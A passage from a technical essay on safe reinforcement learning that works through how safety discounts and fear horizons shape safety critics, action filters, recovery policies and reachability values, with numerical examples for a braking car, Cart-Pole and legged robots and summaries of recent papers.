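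A designer can compensate by lowering the threshold. In a deterministic environment, an action that enters an irrecoverable state has a value of at least $\gamma_s^{H^*+1}$, whatever policy follows, where $H^*$ is the longest possible delay before the catastrophe (about 25 steps for the car). With a discount of 0.84, a threshold just under 0.011 would catch every action that puts the car in an irrecoverable state. With a discount of 0.7, the threshold would have to be about 0.0001, and a neural network is unlikely to estimate such small values reliably.

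Lowering the threshold doesn't correct a recovery policy's choice between two dangers. Suppose one action brings a 50% chance of failure in two steps, and another brings certain failure in six. With a discount of 0.7, the critic's values are 0.25 and 0.12. A recovery policy that minimises the critic's value, as in Recovery RL, would choose certain failure because it comes later.

If the critic instead estimates the chance of reaching safety, the discount has the opposite effect and understates safety. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a backup policy to bring a system into a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. In a deterministic system, their value is the discount to the power $N$ if the system arrives safely in $N$ steps, and 0 if it fails or never arrives. If the safe region for the car is a standstill,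 a car 30 m from the obstacle can brake into it in 25 steps. With a discount of 0.84, its value is only 0.013, even though the manoeuvre always works. A designer who required a value of at least 0.1 would forbid this safe state.

### Tracking a safety margin

A 0-or-1 indicator carries no information about how close the agent came to failing. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, replaces it with a *safety margin* $g(s)$, which is negative in a catastrophe and positive or zero elsewhere. For the car, the margin can be the distance to the obstacle, continuing below zero if the car would end up inside it. The value of a state is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it acts as well as possible:

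$$V(s)=\min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so its value is +5 at a distance of 30 m and −5 at 20 m. The sign of the value identifies the safe set exactly, so there is no threshold to choose.

This equation has more than one solution. If a car stays parked 30 m from the obstacle, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes $V=\min\{30,V\}$. The correct answer, 30, satisfies it, but so does −10 or any other number below 30. If the learner's first guess is too low, further updates won't correct it.

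Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version in 2019 to solve this problem. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on it. Without the hostile disturbances that they also allow for, it is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma_s)\,g(s)+\gamma_s\min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

With probability $1-\gamma_s$ the run ends now and the agent gets its present margin; otherwise the run continues. For the parked car, 30 is now the only solution. In general, each round of updates to all states multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma_s$. This makes the update a *contraction*, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any first guess.

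However, the discount also changes the answer, because the value now mixes in the comfortable margins the car has before the crash, and these can outweigh the crash. The next table applies the equation to the car at 20 m, braking as hard as it can. The last column shows how many rounds guarantee a tenfold reduction in the initial error.

| Safety discount | Value at 20 m | Sign | Rounds for a tenfold smaller error |
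|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | +11.9 | wrong | about 13 |
| 0.95 | +3.4 | wrong | about 45 |
| 0.98 | −1.1 | right | about 114 |
| 0.99 | −2.9 | right | about 229 |
| 1 | −5 | right | no guarantee |

With a discount of 0.84, which was enough for the failure critic at a threshold of 0.1, this version marks a doomed car as safe. Rao and colleagues, following Fisac and colleagues, therefore define the safe set as the states whose values are zero or positive in the limit as the discount approaches 1. This is why the discount is raised during training. Starting with a low discount lets the estimates settle quickly, and each increase then begins from estimates that are already roughly right.

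Rao and colleagues learn the task and the safety values at the same time, which makes convergence harder to guarantee. They cap the value of a task action by its safety value, and their safety values describe the policy being learned, not the safest possible one. Each update is a contraction as long as the other set of estimates stays fixed. But when the task estimates change, the policy and its safety values can change abruptly, so they update the safety estimates faster than the task estimates. They report almost no violations in tests after training.

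### When the safe set survives discounting

A different equation avoids the conflict between convergence and the correct sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time but always stays positive. They develop the theory in continuous time for a system that tries to reach a target, and note that avoidance works the same way. For the car, one step of the update would be

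$$V(s)=\min\left\{g(s),\ \gamma_s\max_a V(s')\right\}$$

A negative margin stays negative when multiplied by a positive number, and no earlier margin can cancel it. The update is still a contraction, so it has a single solution at any discount below 1. With a discount of 0.84, the car at 20 m now has a value of −0.13, which is far from the true worst margin of −5 but has the correct sign.

Over an unlimited future, the discounted margin of a car that stays safe shrinks toward 0, so safe states have a value of exactly 0 and only negative values indicate danger. A learned estimate must therefore distinguish −0.13 from 0, or −0.006 from 0 with a discount of 0.7. The equation preserves the safe set exactly, but a low discount still makes distant danger hard for a neural network with ordinary estimation errors to detect.

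Yun and colleagues use the discounted value only to train the backup policy. To decide whether a state is safe, they simulate that policy forward for a fixed time and check that it reaches the safe region without a violation. In a lane-keeping task, the safe set they found covered 98% of the largest possible one on the cross-section they examined. In the main experiments, on lane-keeping and on a simulated drone flying a loop under a ceiling, their full method had no violations in 10,000 test runs each. The method requires an accurate model of the system and a region already proven safe.

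For a fixed policy in a deterministic environment, the discount changes only the size of these probability-style values. At any discount between 0 and 1, the failure critic is positive exactly when the policy eventually fails, and the safe-arrival value is positive exactly when it arrives safely. The discount affects which states count as safe once the designer sets a threshold above zero. Such a threshold is hard to avoid in a noisy environment, because almost every state has some small chance of failure and a threshold of zero would forbid nearly everything.

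In a noisy environment, the discount can also change which policy looks best. Suppose one backup policy always reaches safety in 10 steps, while another reaches it in 2 steps half the time and otherwise fails. The reliable policy has the higher value with a discount of 0.95 (0.60 against 0.45), but the riskier one does with a discount of 0.84 (0.35 against 0.17).

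## Short horizons: when the warning comes too late

If the fear horizon is shorter than the distance from the point of no return to the crash, the first warning comes when the agent can no longer escape. An action filter or a recovery policy then fails, and will fail the same way on the next run. A penalty can still work, because the agent can learn from repeated crashes to act earlier.

### Filters and recovery policies

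With SQRL's default settings, the braking car gets its first warning 12 m from the obstacle, less than half the distance it needs to stop. The filter then rejects driving on, which has a critic value of 0.12. Full braking delays the collision to the seventh step, which lowers the value to 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1. The filter therefore accepts full braking as safe even though a collision is certain. One step later, full braking also has a value of 0.12, and the filter rejects every action.

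SQRL then falls back on the action with the lowest estimated chance of failure. For the car, that action is full braking, which reduces the impact speed from 20 m/s to about 14 and the kinetic energy by roughly half. The slower impact is better for a passenger, but the designer has marked any contact as a catastrophe, so the outcome is no better by that measure.

The fallback did better in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these actions typically steadied the robot and avoided a failure, but limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the run. The robot can therefore sometimes recover from a state in which the filter rejects everything, because SQRL checks only a sample of actions, the critic may overestimate the risk, and a failure may be likely without being certain. Once a catastrophe is unavoidable, however, the fallback can only choose which one occurs, and in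 a deterministic environment it picks the one that comes latest, even if another would be milder.

A handover also has to come early enough for the policy that takes over to stop the car. If the recovery policy brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 8, it needs 50 m to stop, and the handover must come about 25 steps before impact instead of 13. If the designer calculated the horizon from the car's best possible braking, the handover would come too late.

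Zheng, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion*, avoid this mismatch by training a critic for one recovery policy. The critic estimates the smallest clearance the robot would have from then on if that policy took over.

### Measured costs of acting late

Zheng and colleagues tested this critic on a simulated four-legged robot walking toward a box at 1.5 m/s. The robot's planner simulates many possible movements over a fixed number of 0.02-second steps, so a look-ahead of 10 steps covers only about 30 cm of walking. The table gives the share of 50 randomised trials that ended in a collision.

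| Look-ahead | Planner alone | With a one-step filter | With the recovery critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| 20 steps | 68% | 68% | not run |
| 50 steps | 58% | 60% | not run |

With a short look-ahead, the planner reacted too late to get around the box. A rough calculation shows why the one-step filter hardly helped. The filter blocks any action that would use up more than 30% of the robot's remaining clearance, after subtracting a 2 cm margin. The robot covers 3 cm per step, so if it walks straight at the box, the filter first intervenes about 12 cm away, four steps before contact.

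The 20-step and 50-step planners had more rounds to refine their plans than the 10-step version, so their results don't isolate the effect of a longer look-ahead. The recovery critic is better evidence, since it kept the 10-step look-ahead and added a check on whether the robot could still recover from the state in which each plan ended. It also needed 100 milliseconds of computing time per plan, compared with 273 for the 50-step planner.

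*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another simulated robot task. An ordinary planner became safer as its look-ahead grew, while methods with a learned safety value were about equally safe at every look-ahead.

These experiments varied how far a planner looks ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) varied the horizon of the safety critic itself, which is closer to varying a fear horizon. Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will get through a set number of steps without failing, and a filter uses this prediction to adjust the robot's actions. They trained it on flat ground and tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground.

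Longer horizons tended to raise the success rate under strong pushes, especially on uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall, but 50 steps did worse. Ju and colleagues present these results as curves and do not state the size of the gain.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of a late handover most directly in *Back to the Familiar Future*. They disturbed a simulated robot arm's work by shifting its gripper or by moving or tipping over an object. The robot then switched to a recovery mode and worked toward an image of the task that its model had generated before the disturbance. It completed 73.3% of tasks when it switched immediately, and 65.8%, 60.0%, 61.7% and 58.3% when it switched after delays of 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps.

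Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. For comparison, the same model without a recovery mode averaged 56.3% across the whole benchmark, so a handover 40 steps late may help little. Shin and colleagues excluded irreversible failures from the benchmark, so delay hurt performance even when the robot could in principle still finish the task.

These experiments measured collisions, falls and completed tasks, mostly with planners and filters. None measured how changing a car's fear horizon affects when it starts to brake.

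### Why a penalty can reach past its window

A penalised agent doesn't need a warning that reaches back to the point of no return, because bootstrapping can carry the penalty the rest of the way. Suppose the fear radius is 6, the task discount is 0.99 and the car drives on at 26 m. At best, it can then brake from 24 m and collide 20 steps later. The last six states and the crash each bring a penalty of $\lambda$, the penalty weight, and these add up to about $5.9\lambda$ when discounted back to the decision at 26 m.

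An agent with exact Q values would therefore brake at 26 m, even though the first penalty is 15 steps away, provided that driving on gains it less than $5.9\lambda$ in task reward. A filter could not brake at that distance, because it ignores any critic value below a fixed threshold. The penalised agent compares two actions, so even a small difference can decide between them.

An experiment with a simulated car on a slippery road fits this account. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained agents to steer around an obstacle and return to their lane. One agent received a safety cost as soon as a learned reachability value indicated that the car could no longer stay safe. Another received the cost only when the car was touching the obstacle or losing stability.

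Neither agent collided in tests over ten random seeds. The second agent's cost gave no advance warning, but it also learned an estimate of future costs with a discount of 0.99, which could provide a warning in earlier states. Both agents also lost reward for collisions. The late cost still hurt performance somewhat, as the second agent reached the target beyond the obstacle in only 70% of runs, compared with 100% for the first, and its safety margin was close to zero.

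Forgetting is one of several things that can stop bootstrapping from carrying the penalty back far enough. The intrinsic fear algorithm keeps old crashes in its danger buffer, but with a radius of 6 this preserves only what the agent learned about the last six steps before a crash. The Q-network has to learn the connection between those steps and the decision at 26 m from its ordinary replay buffer. Once the car brakes in time, it no longer visits 20 m or 16 m at full speed, so the network can forget that those states are dangerous and may again rate driving on at 26 m above braking. With a radius of 13, the fear model would penalise the move from 26 m to 24 m directly.

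Approximation errors have a similar effect. Q-learning uses the highest estimate at the next state, so a single overrated action can keep the penalty from reaching earlier states. If the network wrongly rates steering at 18 m as an escape, 20 m looks survivable too, and so does every state before it. More estimates have to be right when the penalty has to propagate further outside the window.

A low task discount weakens the penalty even when every estimate is exact. In the example above, the total penalty falls from $5.9\lambda$ to $1.2\lambda$ with a task discount of 0.9 and to $0.02\lambda$ with 0.7. A small penalty weight can likewise leave the total below what the agent gains by driving on.

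In Lipton and colleagues' experiments, intrinsic fear did not seem to help when the radius was so small that only doomed states received a penalty. For an exact learner, such a penalty would only increase the penalty for crashing. Their finding therefore probably reflects forgetting and approximation errors, the problems they set out to solve.

A filter also has the advantage of taking effect at once, while a penalty has to change the policy first. Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with an agent that started from the same pre-trained policy but used the critic's risk estimate as a penalty. In Drunk Spider, all the methods learned the task, but only SQRL stayed safe while learning, with a failure rate of 1%. The critic's 5-step horizon was evidently long enough for that task, so the comparison favours the filter when the warning comes in time but doesn't test what happens when it comes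 late.

### The Cart-Pole runs

The best-known report of a fear radius that was too short comes from Lipton and colleagues' work on Cart-Pole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A catastrophe occurs if the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen.

Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius, with erratic results. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others had many catastrophes. The researchers inspected the fear model's outputs by hand. In the bad runs, the output was non-zero for exactly the last 5 moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. In the better runs, the outputs often lay between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers suspected that the gradation between mild and certain danger gave the Q-network a richer signal.

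They set the radius to 20 for Cart-Pole, and their agents then far outperformed ordinary deep Q-networks. However, this was not a controlled sweep. They give no catastrophe counts for the short radius, don't say how many runs they inspected, and report no results for radii in between.

The good and bad runs in the comparison also seem to have used the same short radius. If so, the radius alone cannot explain why some agents failed and others did not. The graded outputs may have helped the successful agents survive, but they may also have been a result of survival. If an agent often recovers from a wobble, the wobbling states end up in both buffers and get intermediate values.

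It is still sensible to widen the radius when a warning covers only the last 5 moves. The Cart-Pole runs are good evidence that 5 moves can be too few, but weak evidence that 20 is the right number.

### Why avoidance is abrupt

Short horizons also tend to produce sudden avoidance. At the edge of a fixed window, the label jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step. An agent that responds only to this signal has no reason to slow down earlier, so it may drive at full speed up to the edge and then brake hard. This can happen even when the warning comes in time. A horizon of 13 steps lets the car stop, but only with full braking. To stop at a gentle 2 m/s², it would have to start braking 100 m away, 50 steps before impact.

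With a low safety discount, the warning has no sharp cutoff, but it rises steeply just before the danger. The table shows the critic's value if the car keeps driving without braking.

| Distance to obstacle | Discount 0.7 | Discount 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 m | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 12 m | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 4 m | 0.49 | 0.90 |

With a discount of 0.7, nearly all of the increase comes when it is too late for the car to stop. A filter makes the response even more abrupt, because it leaves the agent's actions unchanged until the value crosses the threshold and then rejects them.

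Ju and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how quickly predicted safety may fall. In each step, the agent may use up only a certain fraction of the margin between its present safety value and the threshold, so the filter can start correcting while some margin remains. This limit helps only if the safety value reflects dangers far enough ahead. The one-step filter that Zheng and colleagues tested follows the same kind of rule but applies it to the robot's present clearance, which is a poor guide to whether the robot can still turn away.

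Such a limit can also be too strict. In a separate set of 50 trials, Zheng and colleagues applied one to the recovery critic's value at every step of a plan. Collision-free trials fell from 100% to 94%, and task success from 94% to 66%. The planner found no acceptable plan on 493 steps, compared with 4 without the limit. When it found none, it used the least bad plan it had.

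## Long horizons: when caution spreads too widely

A longer fear horizon gives an earlier warning, but it also marks more states as dangerous, and the agent may need to pass through some of them. In *Freeway*, the chicken can't score without walking in front of cars. If the fear radius is wide enough, the danger zone covers every lane and only the kerb is free of the penalty. In a noisy environment, almost any agent fails eventually, so a critic with a long enough horizon assigns a high risk to every state, whatever the agent does there.

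### What a wide danger zone can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much task reward their penalty can cost. Suppose that the task reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the fear model outputs at most 1 inside the danger zone and 0 outside it. Let $R(\pi)$ be the average task reward per step under a policy $\pi$, and $R_F(\pi)$ the same average after subtracting the fear penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be a best policy for the original task and $\tilde\pi$ a best policy for the penalised one. If $\pi^*$ spends a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, their Theorem 1 says that

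$$R(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ R(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. (With a task discount below 1, the averages and the share count early steps more heavily.) The proof has three steps:

1. The policy $\pi^*$ pays at most $\lambda$ for each step in the zone and nothing elsewhere, so $R_F(\pi^*)\ge R(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon$.
2. The policy $\tilde\pi$ is the best one for the penalised task, so $R_F(\tilde\pi)\ge R_F(\pi^*)$.
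3. The penalty is never negative, so removing it can't lower the average: $R(\tilde\pi)\ge R_F(\tilde\pi)$.

Together, these give the theorem. If the best policy never enters the zone, the penalty causes no loss. But widening the radius adds states to the zone and removes none, so $\varepsilon$ can't fall and may rise. In the hill game *Adventure Seeker*, Lipton and colleagues used a penalty weight of 40. At that weight, once $\varepsilon$ reaches 2.5%, the theorem allows a loss of 1 per step. This is the highest reward the game offers, so the theorem no longer rules out any possible loss.

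The same game gives a rough idea of how much reward a wide radius loses. With steps of 0.01 and no noise, a radius of 5 puts every height above 0.95 in the danger zone, while a radius of 20, the setting for Cart-Pole, would put every height above 0.80 there. The reward is the player's height, so a player who stays just below the zone earns about 0.95 per step with the narrow radius and 0.80 with the wide one, about 16% less. Entering the wider zone would add at most 0.20 per step but bring a penalty of up to 40.

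Falling off the left edge of the hill is a catastrophe too, so a radius of 20 also marks everything below 0.20 as dangerous. At a radius of 50, the two danger zones meet and cover the whole hill. Every step then incurs a penalty of 40, so the player does best by falling off as soon as possible.

Noise forces the player to keep some distance from the top in any case. With a task discount of 0.99, a rough calculation puts the best turning point near 0.95. A radius of 5 therefore causes very little loss, even though the best policy would spend much of its time in or near the zone and the theorem would give no guarantee. At a radius of 20, the theorem allows a loss of about 40 per step, while the actual loss is about 0.15. So a large $\lambda\varepsilon$ doesn't necessarily mean that the penalty is doing harm.

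These figures assume that the fear model follows the paper's definition of danger. A trained model might give lower danger estimates, because the safe buffer can also contain states from runs in which the player stood at 0.85 and survived.

### How background risk builds up

A safety critic can become overcautious even when no particular danger is near. Suppose that the agent has the same small chance $p$ of failing at every step, whatever it does. All safe states then have the same critic value $v$. On the next step the agent fails with probability $p$, which has a value of 1, and otherwise it reaches another safe state with value $v$. The critic's equation becomes

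$$v=\gamma_s\left[p+(1-p)v\right]$$

and solving for $v$ gives

$$v=\frac{\gamma_s p}{1-\gamma_s(1-p)}$$

If we again treat $1-\gamma_s$ as the chance of a harmless ending at each step, the value is close to one half when $p = 1-\gamma_s$, because the two endings are then equally likely.

| Safety discount | One failure in 10,000 steps | One failure in 1,000 steps | One failure in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
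| 0.7 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

If every action carries the same background risk of one failure in 1,000 steps and the threshold is 0.1, a filter with a discount of 0.7 is unaffected by that risk. At 0.99 the estimated risk is just below the threshold, and at 0.999 the filter rejects every action. It then has to choose the action with the lowest estimate, even though all the actions are equally risky.

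How much this matters depends on the task. The walking robot that Srinivasan and colleagues trained fell in about 5% of runs of up to 500 steps, or roughly once in 10,000 steps. By this formula, its background value would be just under 0.1 even at a discount of 0.999. A car with one fatal accident in 100 million miles has a background value close to zero at any discount in the table.

A designer could raise the threshold to allow for the background risk. With a discount of 0.999, one failure in 1,000 steps and a threshold of 0.6, the filter accepts ordinary actions and rejects any with more than about a 20% chance of failing on the next step. But if the agent improves to one failure in 10,000 steps, the background value falls from 0.50 to 0.09, and the filter then accepts actions with up to a 56% chance of immediate failure. To keep the filter equally strict, the designer would have to keep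 lowering the threshold as the agent becomes safer during training.

A long fixed window also spreads caution too widely. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of failing is 0.5% within 5 steps, about 5% within 50 steps, and 63% within 1,000 steps.

### Pessimism about later actions

The failure rate $p$ is that of the policy the critic evaluates. A critic that learns from a mixture of old policies therefore rates even cautious actions as more dangerous, because those policies acted recklessly afterward. For this reason, SQRL trains its critic on filtered runs.

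This pessimism grows with the horizon. Suppose the old policies failed once in 100 steps. Their recklessness adds about 0.02 to the value of a harmless action with a discount of 0.7, but about 0.50 with a discount of 0.99, far above a threshold of 0.1. A short horizon gives some protection because it includes only the next few reckless actions.

This protection weakens when the policy fails often. At a discount of 0.7, the background value reaches 0.1 if the policy fails about once in 21 steps, which is plausible for a robot that has barely learned to stand. This may partly explain why the critic in SQRL rejected most safe actions early in training. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained the walking robot's critic online, on runs from the latest policy. The robot fell less often on average during pre-training and later earned significantly more reward on the faster walking task, which they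 attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

Some pessimism can be useful. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a critic of the exploratory policy with a critic of the recovery policy and finds that the exploratory policy's critic was better at signaling danger. Its values fell evenly in all directions with distance from an obstacle, unlike the other critic's. This is probably because a good recovery policy escapes from most states, so its critic gives little warning until escape becomes difficult. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) adds pessimism deliberately by training the critic to overestimate the probability of failure.

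Psychologists have studied the same mechanism in people. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), a review of safe learning in animals and machines, describes a form of Q-learning with adjustable pessimism. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by its best action, while the pessimistic version uses a weighted average of the values of the best and worst actions, with weight $\beta$ on the worst. *Anxiety, avoidance, and sequential evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) used this version to model anxiety as an unrealistic belief that later attempts at avoidance will fail.

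Suppose an agent walks toward a cliff, and at every step it can turn away at no cost or walk on. Falling has a cost of 1. One step from the edge, the worst action has a cost of 1 and the best has a cost of 0, so the state's expected cost is $\beta$. Two steps from the edge it is $\beta^2$, and at $n$ steps it is $\beta^n$, ignoring the task discount. With $\beta=0$, the agent has no fear anywhere on the path, because it can always turn away later. With $\beta=0.5$, the expected cost stays above 0.1 up to 3 steps from the edge, and with $\beta=0.9$, up to 21 steps.

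Pessimism about later actions therefore extends the fear horizon, as a higher safety discount does. It also spreads fear to states before the point of no return, where there would be none if the agent assumed its later actions would be safe. Raising the safety discount can't spread fear to those states in a deterministic world if the critic evaluates a policy that always turns away in time, because that policy's chance of failure is zero at any discount.

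### Over-caution in experiments

Ju and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a long horizon can make an agent too cautious. Their 50-step critic tended to perform worse than the 25-step one, especially with stronger pushes and on uneven ground. They report that longer-horizon critics tended to overestimate the risk in these conditions, so the filter intervened more often, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate. They also blame the difficulty of training a critic with a long horizon, so the worse results don't come purely from looking further ahead.

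In a separate comparison, they measured how much earlier warnings increase false alarms. They trained a second predictor, with a shorter horizon than their own critic, using the labels from SafeFall, a method for falling humanoid robots. These labels mark only the last 5 steps (a tenth of a second) of a run as unsafe, the first two thirds as safe, and the rest as ambiguous.

| | SafeFall labels | Ju and colleagues' critic |
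|---|---|---|
| Average warning, flat ground | 12 steps | 30 steps |
| Average warning, uneven ground | 17 steps | 25 steps |
| Missed failures, flat ground | 16.8% | 8.0% |
| Missed failures, uneven ground | 24.8% | 17.6% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 1.3% | 6.1% |

Their critic flagged danger earlier and missed fewer failures, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. Besides having a different horizon, it combines several networks and gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. The error rates cover only the last five steps of each run and are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of about 60% for both predictors. The direction of the trade-off is plausible, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

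In SQRL's cube-rotation task, the agent was overcautious even with a short horizon. A simulated hand first learned to give a cube a quarter turn, then had to turn it 1.5 times as far. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute both the agent's fewer drops and its weaker performance to a policy that can be overly cautious. They give no figures for this task and don't attribute the caution to the safety discount. With the default settings, the horizon was 6 steps in runs of 100, so a distant danger is an unlikely explanation. The critic may instead have overestimated the risk of larger turns because its training data included few successful ones.

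Sanchez and colleagues attribute their agents' anxiety-like behaviour to the threshold for the fear penalty. When the threshold is low, even a loose match with a dangerous example brings a penalty. They liken this to over-encoding, in which people with generalised anxiety disorder attach fear to irrelevant features of a threat. In one run at the lowest threshold, the agent moved to a place where it received no fear penalty and avoided anything that resembled danger. Agents with a high threshold took more risks and ended their episodes sooner.

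The results only partly fit this account. The middle threshold gave the longest episodes, although its lead over the lowest was small compared with the variation between runs. Agents with the lowest threshold also found the goal more consistently than those with the middle one. If lower thresholds simply made agents more cautious, the lowest should have given the longest episodes and the fewest visits to the goal. Average goal rewards were close to zero throughout, so the experiment can't show how much useful behaviour the extra fear prevented.

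The threshold also changed which states the agent feared, even though the penalty still covered sequences of about three steps. A fear signal can therefore be too broad without reaching further back in time. A fear model with a wide radius may have both problems, because the earlier states it learns from resemble the catastrophe less and ordinary states more.

A longer horizon doesn't always make a difference. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of a learned safety filter on Cart-Pole with discounts of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, using ten random seeds for each. Neither the final return nor the number of safety violations changed significantly, possibly because standard Cart-Pole has no random disturbances, so a competent agent accumulates little background risk. On a simulated walking task, however, removing a regularisation term on the filter's actions made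 the filters overly restrictive and lowered the return. Filter design can therefore cause over-caution even when the discount stays the same.

### When caution is right

An agent that avoids a large area may be avoiding a real danger. A car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in 25 m on a dry road, so a warning 60 m from an obstacle comes much earlier than necessary. On snow, if the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to stop, and the same warning comes too late.

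Zorowitz summarises the principle as "if danger can be avoided later, it poses no threat now". This assumes that the agent will avoid the danger later. A designer can test the assumption by starting the agent in states that the fear model or critic flags, handing control to the policy that would take over in practice, and counting the failures. The designer then repeats the test from ordinary states. If the failure rates are similar, the warning reflects background risk or pessimism, and the designer can shorten the horizon. If failures are much more common from the flagged states, the caution is justified.

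The test needs many trials when failures are rare. For example, seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The test also requires a simulator or a setting where failures do little harm. The fear model's output can't replace the test, because that output can be far above the true risk.

The designer can also retrain the agent with a shorter horizon. If the reward rises and failures don't, the longer horizon was unnecessary. If both rise, the choice depends on how bad a failure is. In the cube task, SQRL gave up some performance for fewer drops, which isn't worthwhile for a plastic cube but might be if the agent were carrying a glass.

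## Why a long horizon is harder to learn

Ju and colleagues attributed the worse results of their 50-step critic partly to the difficulty of training it. A longer horizon makes training harder because the critic needs more updates to pass a warning back from the catastrophe to earlier states, small errors add up over more steps, and the outcomes the critic learns from vary more. Looking further ahead in each update eases the first two problems but makes the third worse.

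### Slow propagation

One-step bootstrapping moves a warning back by one step per update. Suppose four states in a row always lead to a catastrophe, and a safety critic with a discount of 0.9 starts with an estimate of 0 for each state. It updates all four once per round, using its estimates from the previous round.

| Round | 4 steps before | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
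| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A lower discount reduces the number of steps the warning has to travel back. With a threshold of 0.1, it has to travel only 6 steps at a discount of 0.7, but 229 steps at a discount of 0.99.

Real critics learn even more slowly, because they move each estimate only part of the way toward its target. If they move it 10% of the way each round, the estimate one step before the catastrophe reaches half its final value after 7 rounds. The estimate 6 steps before takes about 57 rounds, and the estimate 13 steps before, the distance the braking car needs, takes about 127.

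The order of the updates also matters. An algorithm that works backward through a recorded run from the crash can carry the penalty's effect to the start of the run in one pass. Most deep reinforcement learning draws steps from the replay buffer at random and loses this advantage.

The other remedy is to look further ahead in each update. A three-step update uses the next three states of the recorded run. If one of them is the catastrophe, the critic learns from it directly. Otherwise, it uses its own estimate at the third state. In the example, the three states nearest the catastrophe get their correct values in the first round, and the fourth state gets its correct value in the second. A *Monte Carlo* update is made after the run ends, so the critic learns the value of every state from the actual outcome, without bootstrapping.

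### Noisy targets

Actual outcomes are noisy training targets. If a state has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, a complete run from it gives a target of either 0 or 1 (ignoring the discount), with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging about 100 such runs brings the standard error down to 0.03. A one-step update instead uses the critic's estimate at the next state, which might vary only between 8% and 12%. This target is less noisy, but any error in the next state's estimate carries over into it.

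A longer horizon makes the target noisier because accidents further in the future affect it. For an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 steps whatever it does, the standard deviation of Monte Carlo targets rises from about 0.03 with a discount of 0.7 to about 0.20 with a discount of 0.99, which is twice the usual threshold of 0.1.

Complete runs can also take a long time to collect. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) calculate that stopping a simulated run after $h$ steps leaves out a share $\gamma^h$ of the total discounted reward, if rewards are spread evenly over time. To keep this share below 1%, a run must last at least 13 steps with a discount of 0.7 and 459 steps with a discount of 0.99.

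With stored runs, a longer look-ahead also takes in more of an old policy's reckless actions.

### How small errors add up

A neural network never fits its targets exactly. Suppose that every update leaves the critic's estimate too high by the same small amount $e$. The target already contains the error at the next state, shrunk by the discount, so the total error $E$ satisfies

$$E=e+\gamma_s E \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E=\frac{e}{1-\gamma_s}$$

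In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove the corresponding upper limit for values calculated from a learned model of the environment. The largest error in these values is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest one-step error.

The next table uses $e=0.01$. Its last column shows the typical error if the errors at successive states are independent and average zero, so they partly cancel.

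| Discount | Errors in the same direction | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.071 |

An error of one percentage point per update can raise the critic's estimate for a perfectly safe state to the threshold of 0.1 when the discount is 0.9, and the accumulated error can grow as large as the critic's whole range when the discount is 0.99.

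Multi-step updates reduce this growth because they rely less on the critic's estimates. In a 20-step update with a discount of 0.99, the estimate at the end has a weight of 0.82. If each update still adds an error of 0.01, the total is at most 0.055 instead of 1.

The task discount has a similar limit. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the standard algorithm TD3 did worse once the discount exceeded 0.99, which corresponds to an effective horizon of more than 100 steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of slow propagation, accumulated error and noise.

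### Learning with a smaller discount

In intrinsic fear, the errors come from the fear model and enter the Q-network's target at every step. The task discount determines how many of them add up. Lipton and colleagues therefore considered an agent that learns with a smaller *planning discount* $\gamma_{plan}$, although the designer still judges it by the task discount $\gamma$.

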